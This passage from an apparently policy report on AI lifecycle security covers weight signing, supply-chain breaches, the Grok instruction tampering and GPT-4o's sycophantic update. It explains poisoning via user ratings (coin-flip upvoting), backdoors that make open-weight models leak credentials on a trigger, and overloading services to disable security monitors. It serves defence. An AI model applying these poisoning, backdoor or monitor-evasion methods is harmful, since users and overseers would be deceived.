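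An intruder who can alter the serving software could also switch off a classifier, change the hidden instructions that accompany each question, or load different weights. Attackers have already compromised software close to this part of the system, in the LiteLLM attack that reached Mercor.

Altered serving software can affect millions of people within hours, but the developer can usually repair it by restarting the machines from a clean copy, so it is less serious than a poisoned training run if it only caused bad answers. It is more serious if the developer's engineers were using the model to write training code, because they would have to check the code it wrote during the intrusion.

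Level 3 includes frequent checks of each machine's configuration against a trusted reference copy. A developer can also send the service a fixed set of questions and look for unexpected changes in the answers, but this test can easily miss a small intrusion. If an attacker has altered one server in 1,000 and the system assigns questions to servers at random, the developer needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of reaching that server. The tests might never detect a change that affects only one customer's account.

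Developers that publish their weights still need to protect integrity. An attacker could replace the official file with an altered version, and everyone who downloaded it would then run the attacker's model. A signed hash lets users check that they have the right file, as long as they get the developer's public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

### Outages and dependence

Public services are an obvious target for attacks on availability. Babel reports that a large-scale cyberattack hit DeepSeek's chatbot on 27 January 2025, the same day the chatbot overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. A sudden rush of new users can also overload a service, so outsiders can't easily tell how much disruption such an attack causes.

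The developer may bear only a small part of the loss from an outage. Suppose a million people use a model at work, and each of them loses an hour of work worth $40 during a four-hour outage. Their employers lose $40 million in total. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns about $9 million in four hours, and it keeps most of that if its customers pay by subscription. Developers do have a commercial reason to prevent outages, as Banerjee and Aarne say, but it may be weaker than their customers would like.

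Most outages leave the model unchanged and don't make rivals' models more capable, though a rival may win some customers. Availability becomes critical when people depend on the model for something that can't wait. A marketing team can write its own copy for an afternoon, but a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients needs another way to do it within minutes.

A second supplier can reduce downtime. If two services are each down 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for only about 30 seconds a year. The real figure would be much higher if both ran in the same company's data centres or if the failed service's customers all switched to the other one. An older model on the hospital's own computers would be less capable but wouldn't depend on either supplier.

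Developers themselves may depend on a model for security. OpenAI includes AI tools among its layers of protection and automatically monitors its agents during tests. If such a monitor shares machines with the public service, an attacker who overloads the service may also disable the monitor. That outage would pass the undermining test, because the attacker could then act in ways the monitor would have detected. A developer can avoid this by running its monitors on separate machines and making agents stop whenever a monitor fails to respond.

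Stopping the agents protects security but reduces availability, and RAND's level 5 goes much further. It forbids staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in the service. A developer can reasonably accept a longer outage to protect its weights, but it should tell customers such as hospitals about this rule before they rely on the model.

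## Updates, learning from users, and retirement

Integrity matters most at this stage, because a developer can change a model's behaviour for all its users within a day, and often does so after less testing than it gave the first release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launch. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. OpenAI reserves red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, for frontier models and releases with risky new features, so a routine update may not go through it. An attacker who gets a change into such an update reaches every user at once and has to get past fewer testers.

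### What an update can change

| What changes | Who can usually change it | How the change reaches users |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training staff, anyone who can write to the storage for approved weights and, through their ratings, users | Serving machines load a new file |
| System instructions, the hidden text that accompanies each question | Product staff and engineers | Almost at once |
| Safeguards, such as classifiers | Safety staff and the engineers who run the service | Serving machines load a new file or setting |
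| Tools, such as web search | The developer's engineers and the outside companies that run the tools | Sometimes without the developer's knowledge |
| Software libraries | Outside maintainers and any engineer who installs a new version | At the next installation |

New weights require a training run, but an employee can rewrite the system instructions in minutes. Some agents also rewrite part of their own instructions. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines systems that edit a written "skill" based on the agent's scores on earlier attempts, without changing the model's weights. Someone who corrupts the scores can change what the agent does, and a check of the weights won't detect it.

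### Replacing the approved weights

Banerjee and Aarne think developers can detect most direct tampering with weights fairly easily. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible in the file, and if the attacker adds random noise, the model's error rate jumps well above the level recorded during training.

They worry more about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the approved one with it. An attacker who has stolen the approved model's weights could add a backdoor with some fine-tuning, and the replacement would answer nearly every question as the original did. Better testing before release wouldn't catch the swap, because the testers never see the model that users get.

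Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints and verifying where they came from at each stage of development.

1. The developer calculates a hash of the exact file that passed the tests. Many services compress the weights before using them, which creates a different file. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself activated hidden behaviour, so the developer should test and hash the compressed version.
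2. Authorised staff sign the hash together with the model's name and version number. They do this with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one.
3. Each serving machine recalculates the hash and checks the signature before it opens the file. The order matters because some common file formats can run code as they load. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 that exploited this weakness, according to Smith and Ingram.
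4. The developer keeps the signing key in a device that makes signatures without ever releasing the key. Two people have to approve each signature, and the device records it.

The check takes little time. If one processor hashes two gigabytes a second, a 1.05-terabyte model takes about nine minutes, or about half a minute if 16 processors split the work.

An intruder who controls the loading software can skip the check, so hardware or a separate machine has to enforce it. The intruder could also load an old model that has a genuine signature and a known weakness. Smith and Ingram describe a similar "downgrade" attack on Keras, a library for building AI models. Keras runs older, vulnerable code when it opens a file from an older version. A serving machine should therefore reject models with version numbers below a set minimum. The developer may need to lower that minimum in an emergency, and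 doing so should require the same two approvals as a new signature.

As with signed training data, a valid signature can't show that the approved weights were sound. If the testers missed a backdoor, the developer will sign the backdoored model and every machine will accept it.

A signature also doesn't protect against the people who control the key. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Requiring two approvals adds little protection if one approver works for the other.

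### The change to Grok's instructions

Signing the weights doesn't protect the system instructions. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. According to xAI's statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

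For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When someone asked for a baseball player's statistics, it gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Newsday reports similar answers to questions about video games and the name of a streaming service.

xAI reversed the change and said that someone had circumvented its review process for instructions, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised three measures, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's instructions, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

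The only account of how this happened comes from xAI. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee for the change, and that it had also blamed its staff in February, when Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. If both explanations are true, one person could still alter Grok's public behaviour without approval three months after the first incident.

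Users noticed the May change quickly because the answers were out of place. An instruction that made Grok recommend slightly weaker security settings to programmers might have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders spot suspicious changes, but it doesn't prove that the service uses the published text. xAI could also sign the instructions and have its servers check the signature, which would take little computing because the text is short.

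### Compromised software libraries

The attack on LiteLLM that led to the breach at Mercor used two malicious versions of the library. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026 before the Python Package Index, the public site that distributes most Python libraries, quarantined them. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library during a longer period, of more than five hours, to check for damage. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to the index, says one of the versions contained a file that ran automatically.

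The malicious code sent any passwords, encryption keys and cloud credentials it found to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its code. The attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload their versions directly to the index, bypassing the normal release process. The public source code did not contain the malicious code, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

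The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations after the breach at Mercor, and that a class-action lawsuit covered more than 40,000 people. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version were unaffected, because it specifies an exact version of every library instead of fetching the newest one.

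A week later, a similar attack reached a system that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications. Attackers had compromised Axios, a programming library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the signing system, which had access to a signing certificate, downloaded and ran the malicious version. Anyone who stole that certificate could have made malicious software look like a genuine OpenAI product. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the code had probably not stolen the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

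OpenAI then began introducing stricter settings for installing libraries, but hadn't finished when another attack came in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says malicious code from the TanStack library reached two employees' devices that didn't yet have the new settings. The code copied some credentials from code repositories that also held signing certificates for several products. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had altered its software in either attack.

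These certificates identify applications, not model weights. But if a developer kept its key for signing weights in an ordinary code repository, a bad library on one engineer's laptop could expose the key. The key should stay in a dedicated device, as in the fourth step of the signing procedure.

OpenAI's new settings include a minimum age for new library versions. If Mercor had waited three days before installing any new version, it would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases. The same rule delays security fixes by three days, so a developer needs a way to approve urgent ones sooner. Waiting also works only if somebody else installs the version first and notices the problem within that time, so it would do little against malicious code that stayed inactive for a month.

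### How user ratings can change a model

Outsiders can influence an update without breaking in if the developer trains on users' ratings or conversations. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could get a model to produce answers they like, give those answers a thumbs-up and wait for the next round of training to reinforce them.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that an attacker could write questions and rate answers, but couldn't write the answers. In one experiment, they aimed to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. Ordinary questions wouldn't work, because the model would reply that no such animal existed, leaving the attacker nothing to upvote. They therefore told the model to flip a coin and reply with either a false statement about wags or a true one, and upvoted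 the false statement whenever it appeared.

Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary ratings. After training, the researchers asked the model about each subject without the coin-flip instruction. They gave it a choice between a true and a false answer, or a secure and an insecure one, and also asked open questions.

| What the attacker wanted | Chosen before training | Chosen after training | Result on open questions |
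|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Little effect |
| Belief in false financial news | 34% | 81% | Little effect |
| Insecure computer code | Not reported | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of answers |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from prompts that added the question "What is a Wag?" after the coin-flip instruction. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the attack.

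The open questions concern conditions closer to ordinary use, where the model mostly did not learn the false claims. In a preliminary trial with half of 10,000 examples poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was much easier to teach. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its training. A coding assistant that learns from ratings is therefore a more worrying target than a chatbot that answers factual questions.

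The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for pre-training. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. A company that trained on a million ratings would dilute 100 poisoned ones a hundred times further, which the study didn't test.

The result also depended on the training method. With a second common method, the model chose the false claim about the animal only about 11 percent of the time, although Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable. The study used small open models and simulated ratings, so it shows that the attack can work but not how many ratings an attacker would need to change a commercial model.

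User ratings can affect commercial models in ways the developer didn't intend. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI thinks the ratings contributed, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them and the added reward weakened the main one, which had kept such behaviour in check. The ratings came from the general public, so the case doesn't show that a small group of attackers could have the same effect.

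*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for unusual patterns in ratings, such as a sudden 400 percent rise in five-star ratings from one region. This should catch a careless attacker but would probably miss one who submits 200 ratings from 200 accounts in different countries. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used far more accounts than that.

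A developer could also discard ratings of any answer that mostly repeats the user's own words. That would stop the coin-flip attack in its present form, because the attacker has to put the false statement in the question. The safest choice is to use ratings only to find problems and have trusted staff write the training examples, but this costs more and captures less of what users want.

Developers can also train models on conversations with users. Users can then supply poisoned examples directly, and the model may learn private details from their messages. The filters and provenance records that developers use for web pages can help. However, a new account under a false name is much weaker evidence of a text's origin than the address of an established website.

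### Going back to a version that works

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday. By Sunday, staff could see a problem, and that night they changed the system instructions to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. Changing the instructions was quicker but only eased the problem.

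Before the release, some expert testers said the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Releasing an update to a few users first is still sensible because it limits the harm from faults that they notice or the developer measures. But it would not have helped in this case, and it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor meant for one customer.

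The longer it takes to roll back a faulty update, the more harm the fault can do. If a service gives 10 million answers an hour and a fault makes one in 10,000 harmful, a rollback that takes 24 hours allows 24,000 harmful answers. To roll back faster, the developer should keep the whole previous release ready to run, including its instructions, safeguards and libraries, because old weights may not work properly with new software. Even a fast rollback can't undo actions an agent has already taken.

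An attack can also prevent a developer from sending an urgent fix. LiteLLM stopped all new releases after the March attack, and a new version was available by 30 March. OpenAI temporarily restricted its code release process after the TanStack attack. Both decisions were reasonable, since a compromised release system could have distributed more malicious code. But an attacker who knew of a separate flaw in the product could deliberately cause such a pause and exploit the flaw during it.

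In that case, the loss of availability passes the undermining test. A developer can prepare by keeping a second release system on separate machines, with its own signing key, and practising with it. The second system needs at least as much protection as the main one, because anyone who takes it over can send a change to every user.

Sometimes a developer has to accept a security risk to keep its products working. OpenAI gave Mac users about a month before it cancelled the certificate that the Axios attack had exposed, because cancelling it at once might have stopped people from installing or opening its applications. OpenAI reduced the risk by arranging with Apple to block new software signed with that certificate by default.

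### Retired weights, logs and credentials

A retired model is still worth stealing if it is better than the models anyone can download. Amodei recently estimated that American developers seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Because DeepSeek and some other leading Chinese companies publish their weights, his estimate gives a rough idea of how long a model keeps that advantage. It doesn't directly measure how far open models lag, and Amodei, who heads a competing company, may see the gap differently from an independent tester.

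Suppose a model is the best in the world when it is released, and its developer withdraws it nine months later. If open models are 12 months behind, stealing the retired weights would still give a thief a three-month lead over the best open model. If the gap is six months, open models have already overtaken it. A developer that replaces its models every four months will therefore retire some that are still well ahead of anything public, and should protect them as carefully as the models it is serving.

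The average gap between a retired model and an open one can hide differences between skills. The retired model may write essays no better than the open one but still be much better at finding software flaws. Before relaxing protection, the developer should compare the two on the abilities that would most help a rival or an attacker. It should also consider how much the retired model has in common with its successor, because a thief could use the retired model to practise getting past safeguards that the newer one still has.

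The developer may need to return to old weights after a bad update, or examine them if someone later finds a backdoor in code that the model wrote. Neither purpose requires as many copies as a public service uses. The developer can keep one or two offline copies, protected like its checkpoint backups, and delete the rest, including those held by outside testers and cloud companies.

After a developer retires a model, some of its logs stay sensitive longer than others. A large collection of the model's answers could help a rival train its own model, but becomes less useful as better models appear. Test records can show weaknesses that later models share. Users' medical or legal questions stay just as private, so the developer should delete them when it no longer has a good reason to keep them.

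Credentials do not lose value as open models improve. A forgotten password for a retired service is as useful as a new one if it also opens the storage system that holds the current weights. Code like that in the malicious LiteLLM versions collects every credential it can find, however old the project. The developer should cancel a service's credentials on the day the service closes, even if it keeps the old weights for years.

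## The full classification, worked for three kinds of developer

A developer that applies the rival-gain and undermining tests to all six stages gets 18 ratings, one for each security property at each stage. The first table gives them for a closed frontier developer, which builds one of the most capable models and keeps the weights private. "Critical" means that a compromise passes at least one test to a serious degree. "Important" means that it passes only partly or in some circumstances, or that it causes a long delay. "Ordinary" means that good general security is enough. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each stage, and a careful assessor could move several by one grade.

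| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preparation | Important (rival gain): a rival can collect public pages itself, but stolen expert-written tasks save it work | Critical (undermining): a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, and removing it may take another training run | Ordinary (neither): backups replace most data |
| Research and algorithm design | Critical (rival gain): a stolen method can improve every later model | Important (undermining): false results mislead designers, but a second team can repeat the experiment | Ordinary (neither): researchers keep what they know |
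| Pre-training and post-training | Critical (rival gain): a half-trained model may be under three months behind the finished one | Critical (undermining): later safety training may not remove a backdoor | Important (delay): losing hardware or checkpoints can cost months |
| Testing before release | Important (rival gain): outside testers usually send queries and hold no weights | Critical (undermining): false results can let a compromised model through | Important (undermining): lost time can mean deciding on less evidence |
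| Storage and serving | Critical (both): a thief gets a working model and can practise attacks on it | Important (undermining): altered software affects many users, but a clean copy repairs it | Important (undermining): an outage can disable security monitors |
| Updates and retirement | Critical (rival gain): retired weights may still beat every public model | Critical (undermining): a change reaches all users, often after fewer tests | Important (undermining): a blocked release system delays urgent fixes |

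Every stage has at least one critical rating, so this developer would learn little from ranking whole stages. The separate ratings are more useful because the developer can use them to direct money towards, for example, secrecy in research and integrity in data collection. Availability is never critical here, partly because the procedure records delays separately. A government trying to keep a lead over a particular rival might rate the availability of training higher.

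### A closed frontier developer

This developer should first fund protection everywhere it keeps current weights, including training clusters, serving machines and archives. Nobody can undo a theft of weights, and the reported assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that leading developers couldn't rely on stopping a determined state. Listing every copy is a good first step because it costs little and the developer can't protect copies it has forgotten. Hardware isolation and limits on outbound traffic cost more, so they should go first to the machines with the most valuable weights.

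The second priority is to control changes at every stage from the dataset to the serving machines. The developer needs records of where data came from, two-person approval for changes to post-training data and scoring code, and signatures that machines check before they load a model. These measures work best together, because a signature on the final weights gives much less assurance if one employee could have altered the scoring code used to train them.

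Test environments come third. The incidents of 2026 clearly showed their weakness, and many of the fixes are fairly cheap, such as blocking connections by default and giving someone the authority to stop a run.

Research secrecy is also critical, but strict compartments rank fourth because they slow research. A developer with a lead of several years should probably fund them before improving its test environments.

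### A developer that publishes its weights

The next table gives the ratings for a developer that lets anyone download its finished models and for a hospital that adapts one of them. Each entry lists confidentiality, integrity and availability in that order. The hospital's ratings also account for harm to patients, which the two tests leave out.

| Stage | Developer that publishes its weights | Hospital |
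|---|---|---|
| Data | Important, critical, ordinary | Critical, important, ordinary |
| Research | Critical, important, ordinary | Ordinary, ordinary, ordinary |
| Training | Important, critical, important | Critical, important, ordinary |
| Testing | Important, critical, important | Critical, important, ordinary |
| Storage and serving | Ordinary, critical, ordinary | Critical, critical, critical |
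| Updates and retirement | Ordinary, critical, important | Critical, critical, important |

Secrecy matters less for a model that will be published, because a thief gains only the time until release. If the developer publishes six weeks after training ends, someone who steals the finished weights on the last day of training has them six weeks early. But the developer may decide after testing that the model is too dangerous to publish, and an earlier theft would take that choice away. A developer that expects dangerous abilities should therefore treat the unreleased weights as critical. The secrecy rating for research stays the same unless the developer also publishes its methods.

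Integrity becomes more important at release because other people can alter a published model and pass it on with few resources. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When someone ran the altered model through a coding tool and the input contained the trigger, the model disclosed the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters.

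Tests of the model's answers could easily miss either change, but a hash would reveal both. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise users of published models to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming that they have the original file before testing what it does. They also suggest that organisations record an unsigned model as an open risk. Users can follow this advice only if the developer signs its files.

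This developer should first fund control over training data and post-training. It can't recall a published model, so a backdoor that gets through will stay in some copies permanently. Independent testing should come second because it is the last chance to stop a release. Testers should examine the compressed versions that people will run, and try removing the safeguards with a little fine-tuning, as some users will. Third, the developer should sign each release with a private key kept on a dedicated device, and publish the matching public key in several places.

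The developer's download site can be offline for a day without much harm, because other companies usually host copies. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make users install it, so it needs a reliable way to warn them.

### A hospital that adapts a published model

Suppose a hospital downloads a model, fine-tunes it on patient records and uses it to help sort emergency patients. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that cost, data privacy and control are common reasons for choosing published models, and that many organisations don't address the risks that come with them. The hospital runs the model on its own computers, so it avoids sending records to an AI company, but it also takes on work the company would otherwise do, such as filtering outputs and watching for attacks.

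The rival-gain test gives the hospital little reason to protect its adapted model, because anyone can download the original and a version tuned to one hospital's records would hardly help a company building frontier models. But the adapted weights may contain memorised parts of the records, so the hospital should protect the weights as it protects the records.

The hospital should spend first on protecting patient data, because a leak can harm patients for years and can't be undone. It should remove names and other identifying details before training, keep the records and the adapted model on a restricted network, and delete working copies afterwards.

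Controlled updates come second. Before using a new version of the model or its software, staff should check the signature, test the new version on a fixed set of past cases and keep the old one ready to restore. If the new version makes no serious errors on 300 cases, the hospital can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1 percent. In a department that sees 240 patients a day, a 1 percent error rate would still affect more than two of them, so a nurse needs to check the model's decisions even after a perfect test.

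Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the hospital can't rule out a backdoor in the original model. The hospital can limit the damage a backdoor could do by blocking the model from accessing the internet or changing records.

Third, the hospital needs a practised procedure for working without the model. At 240 patients a day, a four-hour outage affects about 40. If a nurse takes six minutes to assess each one, covering the outage takes a modest four hours of one nurse's time. But patients often arrive in clusters, so the hospital should base its staffing on a busy evening rather than the daily average.

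### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on securing AI has developed quickly since November 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA led work on international guidelines for secure design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In January 2025, the UK government set out similar ideas in a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it intended as the basis for a global standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the resulting European standard, EN 304 223, builds on both documents.

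The European standards body ETSI adopted that standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia endorsed it early, and the entry in its national catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard. A company can therefore follow it voluntarily, or a customer can require it in a contract.

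The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Its security commitments apply only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these commitments would apply to about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

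| Stage | ETSI standard | Security and testing rules in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Heavy: records of origin, checks and cleaning | Light: check training data for tampering |
| Research | Light: separate development environments, no specific rules for secret methods | Light: general security measures, no specific rules for secret methods |
| Training | Moderate: access controls and separate environments | Heavy on secrecy of unreleased weights, light on integrity |
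| Testing | Moderate: security tests, preferably by independent testers | Heavy: outside evaluators with enough time and access |
| Storage and serving | Moderate: limits on queries, logs and recovery plans | Heavy on secrecy of unreleased weights, nothing on outages |
| Updates and retirement | Moderate on updates, light on disposal | Moderate: new risk assessment after major changes, protection until deletion |

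ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 72 numbered provisions: 57 on design and development, five on deployment, eight on maintenance and two on end of life. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the development provisions include recovery plans and limits on customers' queries, which matter most once a model is in use. But the two provisions on disposal give little help to a developer deciding how to guard the weights of a retired model that is still more capable than public ones.

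The standard suits the hospital quite well. Anyone who adapts a model counts as a developer, so the hospital is responsible for development as well as for running the system. It has to repeat evaluations on a released model it plans to use, and it may keep private training data only in its training and development environments. Under the standard, a developer should also treat a major update as a new model and test it again. The standard is much less helpful to a frontier developer worried about spies, because its main provision on secret weights calls for "proportionate protections" without specifying which attackers those protections should stop.

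The EU code has the opposite emphasis. Its security appendix lists 25 objectives, ten of which deal with unreleased weights. Developers have to keep a register of every place that stores the weights, encrypt them and limit who can reach them. Where appropriate, the code also asks for confidential computing, which RAND puts at level 4. But developers choose which attackers to defend against, and the code requires them to consider only insiders and non-state outsiders by name. Defending against those two groups is close to the aim of RAND's level 3.

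Only one of the 25 objectives specifically addresses tampering with training, and none covers keeping a service running. Measures such as software updates and background checks also protect integrity, and the code separately mentions filtering training data as a possible safety measure. But the imbalance remains, and the appendix includes no requirement to sign model weights or have two people approve changes to them.

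Developers can stop applying the security commitments to a model once they publish its weights, or if a more capable model is public. These exemptions make sense for secrecy but less sense for integrity, because they remove the duty to check training data for tampering along with the duty to keep weights secret. A backdoor in an exempt model could harm a bank's customers just as much as one in a model that isn't exempt.

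The code appears more demanding on testing than current practice. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while Irregular says it typically completes its simulations for a release within 48 to 72 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Irregular's work is only one part of a model's evaluation. The code also forbids developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission, which should help keep test questions secret.

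The EU has begun to enforce the underlying law. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests came only a few weeks after several widely reported security incidents at AI companies. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't yet tell which stages it will examine most closely.

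### Is integrity neglected?

In a report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne claim that integrity gets too little attention and that markets already protect availability. The EU code supports the first claim. The ETSI standard is evidence against it because it covers integrity well, with provisions for data records, published hashes and logs of changes to a model's instructions. According to the standard, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. But developers still lack graded levels showing how much protection against tampering is enough for a given attacker.

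Criminals may be part of the reason. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect them to attack integrity often, because stolen data and ransomware make them more money. Developers therefore get frequent practice at stopping theft and disruption, but they rarely see small, clumsy backdoor attempts from which they could learn where their defences fail.

Neglect would matter less if the danger were small, and there is little evidence of deliberate attacks outside the laboratory. The report's main example is Pliny's supposed backdoor in DeepSeek R1. In an earlier, shorter essay, Banerjee instead gave the example of xAI's Grok 4, which Pliny's posts on X had accidentally trained to drop its safeguards when Pliny's name appeared. Banerjee added that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public code repositories. These may be two separate cases, but neither is strong evidence that people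 are already carrying out such attacks on purpose.

State-backed attempts also seem to have had little effect so far. Russia's Pravda network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles that seem designed for AI companies' crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed a model through its training data. In one preliminary study, only 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation, mostly on subjects with few reliable sources.

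Banerjee is also unsure how dangerous simple backdoors are. If the trigger is common, such as any sign that code comes from an American company, testers will probably set it off. An obscure variable name may keep the backdoor hidden, but the backdoor then affects only projects that contain that name. An attacker can get around this limit by adding the name to a few valuable projects they have already broken into. Banerjee suggests that a trigger could also spread if many AI agents run on the same model and pass it to one another, though he presents this as a quick thought he hasn't fully tested.

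The claim of neglect therefore holds for graded protection and for the EU's security rules, but less well for standards in general. The critical ratings for integrity depend on controlled experiments and on how hard the damage is to repair, since known attacks alone wouldn't justify them.

### Markets and deliberate attacks by states

Commercial incentives help prevent ordinary outages, but they are much weaker for a deliberate attack by a state, which may happen once or never and could cause losses far beyond the company.

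Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a state disables a developer's main cluster for two months. If this would cost the company $2 billion, preventing it is worth up to $20 million a year to the company. If its customers and its home country would lose another $18 billion, prevention is worth $200 million a year to everyone together. A sensible company would spend at most $20 million a year, even if its managers estimated the risk perfectly. Competition could reduce that further, because spare power equipment raises costs without improving the model.

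Banerjee and Aarne do not study attacks that slow down training infrastructure, but they consider them quite plausible, especially in an intense race between the United States and China. Banerjee mentions two cases of states sabotaging a rival's technology: Stuxnet and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. He knows of few others, but points out that the most successful sabotage is the least likely to become public.

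In both precedents the attacker corrupted information or equipment and hoped nobody would notice. A state that wanted to delay an AI developer might do the same, for example by causing a fault that wastes a tenth of the cluster's computing power. Backup generators wouldn't help against such a fault. A government that wants protection from this kind of attack would have to pay for some of it or require it by law, and would also need to share what it knows about likely attackers.

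Market incentives to prepare for outages are also weak for the hospital. Someone in an ambulance doesn't choose an emergency department by the reliability of its software, so the hospital loses few patients to competitors after an outage. It has to prepare anyway because of its duty to patients.

### Does a ranking send attackers to the weakest stage?

One objection to any ranking is that attackers adapt. If a developer spends heavily on its critical stages, a sensible attacker will try the ones it rated ordinary. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because companies know that outsiders try to poison the web but may underestimate their own insiders. They cite no measurements for this, but if they are right, the focus on web data has already left post-training data as a better route for attackers.

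Attackers consider both how easy a theft is and how much it would gain them. Suppose stolen weights are worth 100 to an attacker, a stolen dataset is worth 10, and each theft has a 20 percent chance of success. On average, an attempt on the weights yields 20 and an attempt on the dataset yields 2. If the developer halves the chance of stealing the weights, an attempt still yields 10, so the attacker has no reason to switch to the dataset until that chance falls below 2 percent. Until then, the developer gains more by improving protection for the weights than by spending equally on both.

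This reply works only if the two assets are separate. If the dataset sits on a server that also holds a password for the training cluster, breaking into that server is worth much more than 10. The developer should then move the password or give the server the same protection as the cluster. Assets rated "ordinary" still need a decent minimum of security, such as the controls that RAND's lifecycle guide repeats in every phase. The developer should use the ranking to decide where to add protection beyond that minimum.

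A detailed ranking could help an attacker because it would show which systems the developer guards least, so the developer should keep its own version confidential. General ratings like those in the tables are much less sensitive, since any competent attacker already knows that model weights are valuable.

### When to change a rating

A stage's rating should change when its connections to other stages change. For the closed developer, research integrity is rated "important" rather than "critical" because a second team can repeat a suspicious experiment. If one AI model does most of the research and also checks it, there is no independent second team, and the rating should rise to "critical". Anthropic's heavy use of Claude for coding suggests some developers may be close to this point.

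Serving integrity should also become critical if the developer trains new models on the current model's answers. Banerjee describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which researchers told a model to like owls and had it generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. This happened only when the two models shared a base model, which is often the case when a developer trains a new version on an old one's output. A brief intrusion into the serving system could therefore have a lasting effect on later models through data that looks harmless.

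Other changes would lower a rating. Retired weights become ordinary once a public model surpasses them on the abilities a thief most wants. Data integrity could fall from critical to important if large experiments showed that poisoned web pages rarely get through real filters and full post-training, or if developers found an easy way to detect the backdoors that get through.

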